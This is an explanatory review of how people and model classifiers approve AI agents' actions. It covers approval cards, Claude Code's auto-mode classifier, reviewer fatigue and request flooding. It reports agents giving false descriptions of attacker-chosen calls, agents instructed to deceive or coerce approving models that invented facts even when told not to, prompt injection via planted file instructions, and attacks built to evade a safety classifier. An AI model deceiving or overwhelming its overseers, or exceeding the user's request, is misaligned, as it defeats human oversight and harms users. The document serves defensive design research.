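The host already stores the user's request, which gives the overall purpose of the task. The reviewer needs the agent's explanation mainly for steps that the request does not clearly cover. Those are also the steps an attacker has to justify, so the explanation is most dangerous when the reviewer most needs it.

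### Simulated reviewers and false descriptions

Kodathala and colleagues measured the danger using computer programs as reviewers. They made 609 pairs, each combining an ordinary user task from the AgentDojo benchmark with one of its attacks. In each pair, the agent requested the attacker's call while claiming to make the call the user wanted. An attack counted as successful only if the forbidden effect appeared in the host's records.

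Four of the simulated reviewers matter here:

- The comparing reviewer checks the whole card against the card that the user's task should produce. Kodathala and colleagues consider it better than any person and treat its results as an upper bound.
- The skimming reviewer reads only the prominent parts, such as the title, recipients, amounts and risk notes. It misses differences at rates the researchers chose, for example 20% for a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign.
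- The careless reviewer approves 30% of requests without reading them and otherwise compares everything.
- The believing reviewer decides from the agent's text whenever the screen contains any.

With false descriptions, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Screen | Comparing reviewer | Believing reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Card worded by the agent | 54% | 54% |
| Host's card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
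| Host's card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The remaining 3% came entirely from actions that the host's policy allowed without human approval, such as fetching a web page, so a better card could not have stopped them. A one-time code did no better than the agent's card (54%), because the code contains nothing about the call it is used to approve.

The middle row follows from how the researchers defined the two reviewers. A program that ignores the record whenever it finds an explanation gains nothing from a better record. The figures are still useful for working out how much depends on the reviewer. Let *t* be the share of decisions that reviewers base on the agent's text. If the remaining decisions are as good as the comparing reviewer's, the expected attack success is:

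with the explanation: 0.54*t* + 0.03(1 − *t*)

without the explanation: 0.05*t* + 0.03(1 − *t*)

If reviewers rely on the agent's text in one decision out of five, 13% of these attacks succeed with the explanation on the screen and about 3% without it. Even occasional trust in the agent therefore accounts for most of the remaining risk. How often people actually rely on the text (*t*) is unknown, and it probably varies with the task and the wording.

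The simulations could not measure what reviewers lose when the explanation is removed, because the simulated reviewer was a program that already had the expected answer and did not need the agent to give a purpose. A person who has forgotten the details of a task might need to know the purpose, and could refuse legitimate actions without it.

### Showing only part of the call

Some payment screens show only the payee and the amount. Kodathala and colleagues tested the effect of this with a partial card that hid everything else from the reviewer, while keeping the approval tied to every value in the call. When the agent described its actions truthfully, the skimming reviewer let 20% of attacks through with the partial card and 6% with the full one. The partial card did not show an injected email's subject, body or extra recipient.

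The partial card also left out the agent's explanation, which made it safer for the believing reviewer than the full card with the explanation. When the descriptions were false, that reviewer let through 18% of attacks with the partial card and 54% with the full card and explanation. A few trusted facts alone can therefore protect a believing reviewer better than a complete record with the agent's explanation underneath. The full card without the explanation was safer than either.

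Moving the card to a phone made no measurable difference. Kodathala and colleagues compared the phone with a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own computer, across 140 combinations of attack scenario and simulated reviewer. Results matched in 137 of them and in every AgentDojo test. The other three differed because only the phone version had an option to permit similar actions.

But no experiment let the attacker control the computer's display, which is the situation a phone is meant to guard against. The tests also did not measure the value of the signed receipt.

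### Fifteen language models as approvers

To test automated approvers, Kodathala and colleagues showed the same requests to 15 current models from nine companies. The set contained 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked somewhat suspicious, such as a large payment the user had asked for. Each model received the user's request and an instruction to approve only what the user had asked for. It judged every request four times under each of three conditions.

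| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The host's card with the agent's explanation | 98% | 16% |
| The host's card without the explanation | 98% | 19% |

The last row is a simple average of the published rates for the 15 models. The first two rows pool all the decisions.

For the weekly report, all 15 models approved the agent's description but refused the host's card. One model justified its approval with "The action matches the user's request exactly", then refused the card because it included a recipient the user had not requested.

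The improvement depended on whether the description contained any trace of the attack. From the description alone, no model caught a hidden recipient, a false account of the action or harmful text hidden by padding. With the card, the models caught all of these. They caught 96% of look-alike web addresses even from the description, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address there. With the card, detection was lowest, at 88%, when the attacker had replaced a value with a plausible alternative in plain view, where the approver had all the facts but still had to notice a small difference.

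Most of the refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test material. The researchers had filled messages and uploads with bracketed stand-in text to avoid using real content. The card displayed that text and the agent's description did not, so some models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. This was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2%.

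The flaw does not explain the result for attacks. The models raised the same objection to only 81 of the 1,348 attack cards they refused, usually together with the real problem. If all 81 counted as missed, the models would still have caught 92%. Kodathala and colleagues conclude from the flaw that a fuller card gives the approver more to object to, so the host has to display content in a form users recognise.

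Removing the explanation box had almost no effect. It changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Without the explanation, eight models refused slightly more harmless requests, one refused fewer and six did not change. An explanation may help harmless requests get approved, but 11 such requests are too few to establish this.

These models read the trusted fields and based their decisions on them, as the design's formal proofs assume reviewers will. Unlike a language model, which reads every line it receives, a person can stop after the first reassuring sentence. Kodathala and colleagues keep the explanation box closed by default, but they did not compare open and closed boxes in their experiments.

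### When the approver cannot check what the agent claims

The 15 models judged one short request at a time, and the card contained the fact that exposed each attack. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more opportunity to argue with the reviewing model. In three settings, one agent sought another's approval for a data-protection proposal, a piece of code with a security flaw, or a research report that had to follow a preregistered method. The reviewing agent had the relevant policy or documents, and every request contained grounds for refusal.

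The researchers told the requesting agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the approver, and it could send up to four messages. They compared its success with runs in which it had no such instruction:

| Instruction | Change in approval rate, all runs | Change when the agent used only the assigned method |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | +31.2 points | +35.5 points |
| Persuade | +18.9 points | +17.7 points |
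| Coerce | +5.7 points | +15.0 points |

Part of each increase comes from persistence, because an instructed agent could keep arguing after a refusal, whereas the first decision was final in the comparison runs. The agents also made false claims in 57% of the conversations meant for honest persuasion, although the researchers had told them not to make anything up.

When agents were instructed to deceive, the approver accepted 43% of requests that came with a false claim and 27% of those that came without one. This comparison is observational, because the agents chose when to lie. The gap also varied between settings, with rates of 48% and 16% for data protection but 48% and 44% for code.

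The smaller gap is not reassuring, because most code-review approvals without a recorded false claim still rested partly on statements about how the company ran its software, such as which traffic could reach it. The requesting agent could not have known these things. The researchers' graders did not count the statements as false because nothing in the documents confirmed or contradicted them, but the approving agent repeated them as fact.

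The approver recognised threats much more easily. When it refused a request after a threat, it named the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that the threat had not affected its decision. Smith and colleagues conclude that an approver's resistance to open pressure is little evidence that it will resist deception.

The two sets of results are compatible, since an automated approver can disregard the agent's text when the record settles the question but may accept an invented fact when the record lacks the relevant information. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as the length of the exchange and the models involved, so this explanation is not proven. Still, it suggests obtaining any outside fact that an argument depends on from the host, or treating that fact as missing.

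### What Claude Code's auto mode withholds from its classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews consequential actions instead of the user, and Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The host strips out the agent's other messages, the descriptions attached to its calls, and the results its tools returned. A person who approves commands by hand does see these descriptions, for example in the prompt to run a project's tests.

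Anthropic wants the classifier to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". Otherwise, an agent could claim that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier, or that a file it was about to delete was its own. Removing the tool results guards against instructions that attackers plant in web pages and files. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier sees the agent's call but not the file. The call would send passwords to an address the user did not mention, which is enough reason to refuse.

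The company tried other combinations before settling on this one. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic suspects that the shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to present its action favourably. A classifier that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the user's messages, the classifier could therefore learn the purpose of the calls without the agent having to state it. The post gives no figures for the size of these differences.

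Removing so much text also removes useful evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because removing the text protects against planted instructions.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Hiding the agent's arguments cannot prevent this kind of error, because the ambiguity is in the user's request.

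Model-written text can also be mistaken for a user's. When one agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the second receives the first one's instructions as if they came from a user. A classifier that trusts user messages would then treat the whole task as authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the classifier can still see that an agent chose it. According to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the classifier now also reviews each message the agent sends to another agent through the product's messaging tool.

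More recently, Anthropic has filled some of the gaps with facts from the host. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built to get past the classifier. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code upload is going to a public or private destination. The classifier also sees the state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved changes. Its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and part of that improvement came on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The agent could have supplied the same facts in an explanation, but facts from the host don't depend on the agent's honesty.

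According to OpenAI's documentation, the model that reviews Codex's actions typically sees the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request. This gives the reviewer the history that Anthropic's classifier lacks, but also text that could mislead it. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it monitors for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer, and the system stops the agent after repeated refusals.

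A test that Anthropic commissioned cannot show whether withholding the agent's text made an automated approver safer, because the agents themselves differed in how well they resisted attacks. None of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. The gap was far larger without any reviewer, when the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the newest Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

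### Claims that the host can check

Removing the explanation also removes whatever was useful in it. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tries to keep the useful part by replacing free text with a form. In a design Zhu and Wang tested in July 2026, the agent declares what the action is for, which tool it uses, what it will affect, where data will go, how risky it is and whether outside text was involved. The server then compares these claims with its own records of the user's request, the tool, the company's policy and the pending call.

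For amounts and numbers of records, the comparison has two parts:

value in the call ≤ value claimed ≤ limit in the user's request

Sets of items follow the same pattern. Applied to the recipients of the weekly report, the rule would be:

recipients in the call ⊆ recipients claimed ⊆ recipients the user allowed

If the agent's explanation lists only the boss as a recipient of the report, the first comparison fails because the call also contains the second address. If it lists both recipients, the second comparison fails because the user named only the boss. The server blocks the email either way, so a false explanation doesn't help the agent send it.

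The check of the claims has three possible results. A contradiction with a known fact leads to denial. Missing evidence or declared uncertainty leads to human review, and so does any high-risk tool. Claims that match can lead to approval. The server combines this result with its ordinary permission rules and its controls on the action's effects, and applies the strictest of the three:

decision = max(permissions, claims, effect controls), where allow < review < deny

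The server takes the strictest result, so an explanation can never make a forbidden action permissible. The call goes to review if the agent reports that it is very uncertain, but reported confidence has no effect. The form also has room for a short free-text summary, which the server ignores when it decides.

Zhu and Wang tested the software on 136 invented requests, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction. Four versions allowed very different shares of those 96:

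| What the server required | Contradictory requests allowed |
|---|---|
| Any written justification | 62.5% |
| A correctly completed form, with no check of the claims | 57.3% |
| Claims that match the call | 36.5% |
| Claims that match the call and all the server's other facts | 0% |

The figures show that the program follows its rules, and they show which rules catch which errors. They do not predict performance on real requests, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the expected answers. The version that accepted any written justification did not evaluate its content, so the 62.5% figure does not measure how persuasive agents are.

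Some models had difficulty filling in the form. Four models completed it for 12 tasks, twice each, and 71 of the 96 first attempts led to the expected decision. Two models succeeded every time, while one succeeded in only seven of 24 attempts, mostly because its answers were not in a readable format. Telling the models what was wrong did not help overall, as eight successful attempts became unsuccessful and three improved. The failures led to extra reviews but did not let harmful actions through, since none of the 64 attempts that should have ended in denial ended in approval.

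It is less clear how much the agent's claims add. In the formulas above, any call outside the user's limits fails whatever the agent claims, so a host could compare the call with the limits directly. The claims add information only when they differ from a call that is within the limits, which may be a sign of confusion or manipulation. In a small test based on AgentDojo, existing rules had already sent all 12 attacks to human review. Checking the claims meant the attacks were denied instead, which gave the reviewer 12 fewer chances to make a mistake but did not stop any attack that would otherwise have run automatically.

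The design depends on the server having a record of what the user allowed. Zhu and Wang assume this record is correct and do not test how software should derive it from an ordinary sentence. Their study had no human participants and did not test what happens when a reviewer approves a request and the action goes ahead. They also disclose that their company maintains the software framework their system works with.

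A reviewer may trust a checked form too much when the underlying facts are wrong. In an earlier experiment, people grew more confident when the screen showed misplaced green ticks. A screen should therefore show which claims the host confirmed and mark the rest as unconfirmed. If the agent adds the boss's assistant to the weekly report's recipients, the host could confirm the address and record that the agent had read an outside email. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the assistant should receive the report.

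## How do frequent approval requests affect the reviewer?

Frequent approval requests make a reviewer less likely to notice a harmful one. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Asking less often can help, but only if the host can identify which requests to leave out.

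Habituation and the prevalence effect probably both contribute to reviewers missing harmful requests. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. A developer who has approved the same kind of command 40 times may approve the next one before reading it. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones, for example when searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons. It can occur even if every request looks different, because a long run of harmless requests leads the reviewer to expect another.

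### Earlier warnings and consent screens

Computer users faced too many requests for consent long before agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite three studies from that time. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw before installing an app. In a 2010 field experiment, *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tended to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembled familiar boilerplate. In a large 2013 study, Akhawe and Felt found that the effectiveness of browser security warnings depended strongly on their design.

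The result on familiar dialogs is a problem for approval cards because a consistent layout makes each card look like the last one. The same layout also helps a reviewer find the recipients quickly.

Software practitioners who use agents told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. Refusing a request can also create more work, because agents typically look for another way to do the task, and the new attempt may need approval too.

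### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the post Anthropic published in August 2026 when it made auto mode the default. An earlier Anthropic post reported 93%. The company takes this high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The rate alone does not prove inattention, because a careful reviewer also approves nearly everything when nearly everything is harmless:

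approval rate = (1 − *p*) × legitimate approval rate + *p* × unsafe approval rate

Here *p* is the share of requests that are harmful. If it is one in 1,000, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. Two reviewers with the same 97% approval rate could also offer completely different protection:

| Reviewer | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | All requests approved |
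|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything harmful and is overcautious about the rest | 97.1% | 0% | 97% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The gap between 3% and 39% is weak evidence about users' attention, because a plan gives them more to disagree with and they may reject one just to change a detail.

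### Dangerous commands planted in coding sessions

The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence because it included a request that every reviewer should have refused. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

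Testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), so their unsafe approval rate was 86.4%. This was about twice the rate among reviewers who saw the exact values in the laboratory study by Hossain and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks, but they also differed in how often requests were harmful.

The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. If both had checked every command and either could have blocked it, they would have blocked 943.

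These results come from a company testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start, because people who approve quickly may get through more prompts in a session. This could help explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but Anthropic does not report how many testers got that far. The experiment also cannot separate habituation from the prevalence effect, because every extra prompt was both a repetition and another harmless request.

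### One harmful request every five days

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer would see one harmful request every five days on average. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were harmful, so each participant saw six harmful requests in about 20 minutes. The reviewer in this example would take about 30 working days to see that many.

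Reading 200 requests a day carefully would take about an hour and 50 minutes at 33 seconds each, the median with that study's consequence card. The reviewer would spend more than nine hours reading for every harmful request that came up. If they caught 13.6% of the harmful requests, as the testers did, they would catch one about every 37 working days. They might never learn about the ones they missed, so from their own experience, reading would seem like a waste of time.

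Sometimes it is. If reading a request costs $0.50 of the reviewer's time and would reveal a harmful action 80% of the time, it pays only if the harm would cost more than:

$0.50 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = $625

It is sensible to skim requests to edit a draft, but a reviewer who gets used to skimming may also skim a request to delete a customer database.

Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, and they call for experiments that vary how often violations occur. Researchers have not yet run these experiments, but laboratory studies probably underestimate how often reviewers approve unsafe actions in everyday use.

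### Turning the prompts off

Many users turn off some or all of the requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program, so in practice they allowed nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

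Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some of the users involved had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Too many prompts can therefore protect people less than a few would, since a user who turns them off also stops seeing the ones about dangerous actions.

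Careless approvals could also affect future models. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward confident, oversimplified summaries, which would make later reviews harder. This is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no experiment of its own.

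### Flooding the reviewer with requests

An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately. Thieves who have someone's password sometimes keep sending login requests to the owner's phone until the owner approves one. A compromised agent can send the reviewer approval requests in the same way.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this attack against their skimming reviewer. It succeeded in every trial without limits on requests, and still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with them. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, and the 95% interval under the default policy runs from 39% to 78%.

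The default limits were fairly strict. The host allowed one waiting request per session and three per user, merged identical retries, accepted at most six calls a minute and locked the agent out after three refusals. They left so much risk because even a few attempts add up. If a reviewer misses a harmful request with probability *m* each time, the chance that at least one of *k* requests succeeds is:

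1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

If a reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a bad request, the chance of approving at least one is 49% after three bad requests and 99% after 20. This assumes that each decision is independent. A real reviewer might become suspicious after the first odd request, or might be tired enough to miss the third more easily than the first.

Limits are still worth having because they stop an attack that would otherwise almost certainly work. They may also cause little disruption for agents that rarely need approval. The harmless AgentDojo tasks in the same study averaged 0.75 prompts each. A coding agent that makes hundreds of requests a day would reach the limits more often, and a user who refused three unwanted edits could lock out an agent that had done nothing malicious.

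### Asking only about risky actions

The most direct way to reduce approval requests is to stop asking about actions that cannot do much harm, such as commands confined to a sandbox. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that letting sandboxed commands run without approval cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

In the worked example, this would reduce 200 requests a day to 32. If the harmful requests all remained, one in every 160 requests would be harmful instead of one in every 1,000. That should weaken both habituation and the prevalence effect, although no experiment has measured by how much.

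The main drawback of a sandbox is maintenance. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure it for each new capability, and that tasks needing the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. A badly configured sandbox also removes the approval prompt without containing the action. Outside a sandbox, the host has to estimate the risk from the command itself, which easily produces excess prompts, as Weng's list of trusted programs shows.

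Kodathala and colleagues simulated the trade-off for sessions of ten tasks, assuming that each prompt made the reviewer more likely to approve the next:

| When the host asks | Attack success per session |
|---|---|
| Before every action | 0.35 |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 0.31 |
| Never | 0.62 |

Asking selectively did slightly better than asking every time. The reviewer made far fewer mistakes on the remaining requests, but actions the host no longer asked about accounted for 0.25 of the 0.31 and offset most of that gain. The ranking changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so a designer cannot use these figures to choose a policy. A falling number of bad approvals is a misleading measure of success if the host has also stopped asking about some dangerous actions.

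People disagree about which actions should require approval. In a 12-person study of Magentic-UI by Mozannar and colleagues, six participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Two wanted more approvals than necessary, to make sure they missed nothing. Those who mentioned payments, emails or subscriptions wanted to approve them. Several were also annoyed when they asked the agent to change its plan and it then asked them to approve the change. Designers could remove that prompt without losing much protection.

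Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should make clear whether an action can be undone. This could help a reviewer decide which requests to read closely, though it would not reduce the number of requests.

### Letting a model choose when to ask

Magentic-UI lets a language model decide whether to ask for approval of actions that fixed rules cannot settle. It is hard to tell whether the model chooses well. Mozannar and colleagues faced this problem when they decided how readily their agent should ask the user for help. They had no correct answers about when to interrupt, so they chose an instruction through informal trials.

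In tests with simulated users, the agent asked for help in only 4.3% to 10% of tasks. Its success rate still rose from 30.3% without a user to 42.6% with a simulated user based on a stronger model, and to 51.9% with one that had extra information about the task. In some tasks, the simulated user also supplied the final answer. These results suggest that rare questions can be valuable, but asking for help when stuck is easier than recognising that an action is dangerous.

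The error rates of Claude Code's classifier give a rough idea of what selective asking could achieve. It has a fast filter that flags anything suspicious and a slower stage that examines only the flagged actions. Anthropic reports that the filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of those in which the agent went too far. After both stages, the rates are 0.4% and 17%. Claude Code normally blocks what the classifier rejects, but a host could ask a person instead. Over the five days of the worked example, the reviewer would see:

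| What the host asks about | Requests in five days | Chance that the harmful request reaches the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 100% |
| Actions flagged by the fast filter | About 86 | 93% |
| Actions flagged by both stages | About 5 | 83% |

A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful requests when asked about everything would need to catch only 16.4% of the harmful requests that both stages flag to do equally well. A reviewer who gets five requests a week instead of 1,000 could probably do that. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's rates apply to these requests, and the miss rates come from just 52 real actions. An attacker who learned what the classifier misses could also avoid the reviewer.

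Yan's experiment included both individual approval and an assistant that asked only when unsure, but it was too short to test whether frequent requests tire reviewers. Participants supervised 18 actions in about 15 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to develop.

Real sessions offer some evidence in favour of automated review. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the severity. The comparison was not randomised, so differences in users or tasks may explain part of the gap.

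Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic concedes in its earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Asking for the reviewer's own view first

A host can also make it harder for reviewers to approve requests without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. They also propose asking reviewers questions at important moments, such as what assumption the approval depends on.

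Before showing the card for the weekly report, the host might prompt the reviewer to type who should receive the email. A reviewer who typed the boss's name could then compare it with the two recipients on the card. This prompt is more useful than a box for general comments, which someone could fill with "looks fine" every time.

The extra work limits how often a host can ask for an answer. If each answer takes 15 seconds, asking for one on each of the day's 200 requests adds 50 minutes, while asking only on the five riskiest adds 75 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and users can often turn off prompts they dislike. The proposal draws on research into other kinds of decisions, so its effect on agent approvals remains untested.

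### Testing reviewers with planted requests

An employer cannot easily tell whether a reviewer who sees one harmful request a week is still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors would also increase the share of requests that reviewers should refuse, to about one in 92 if two were planted each day in the worked example.

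Catching a few planted harmful requests in a row is weak evidence that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who misses a quarter of harmful requests still has a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of catching ten in a row. The planted requests must also resemble real dangers, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests and continue to miss real ones.

A host can also look for signs of fading attention without planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that do not rise when the actions become more complex. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows the host records reading time can wait before clicking.

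Planted test requests also conflict with trusted rendering, because the card shows an action that is not pending. The host would need a separate, tightly controlled way to display tests. It would also need to ensure that approving a test runs nothing, and to label the record so that nobody later mistakes it for consent to a real action. Reviewers should know in advance that tests occur, but they may then mistake a real attack for a test.
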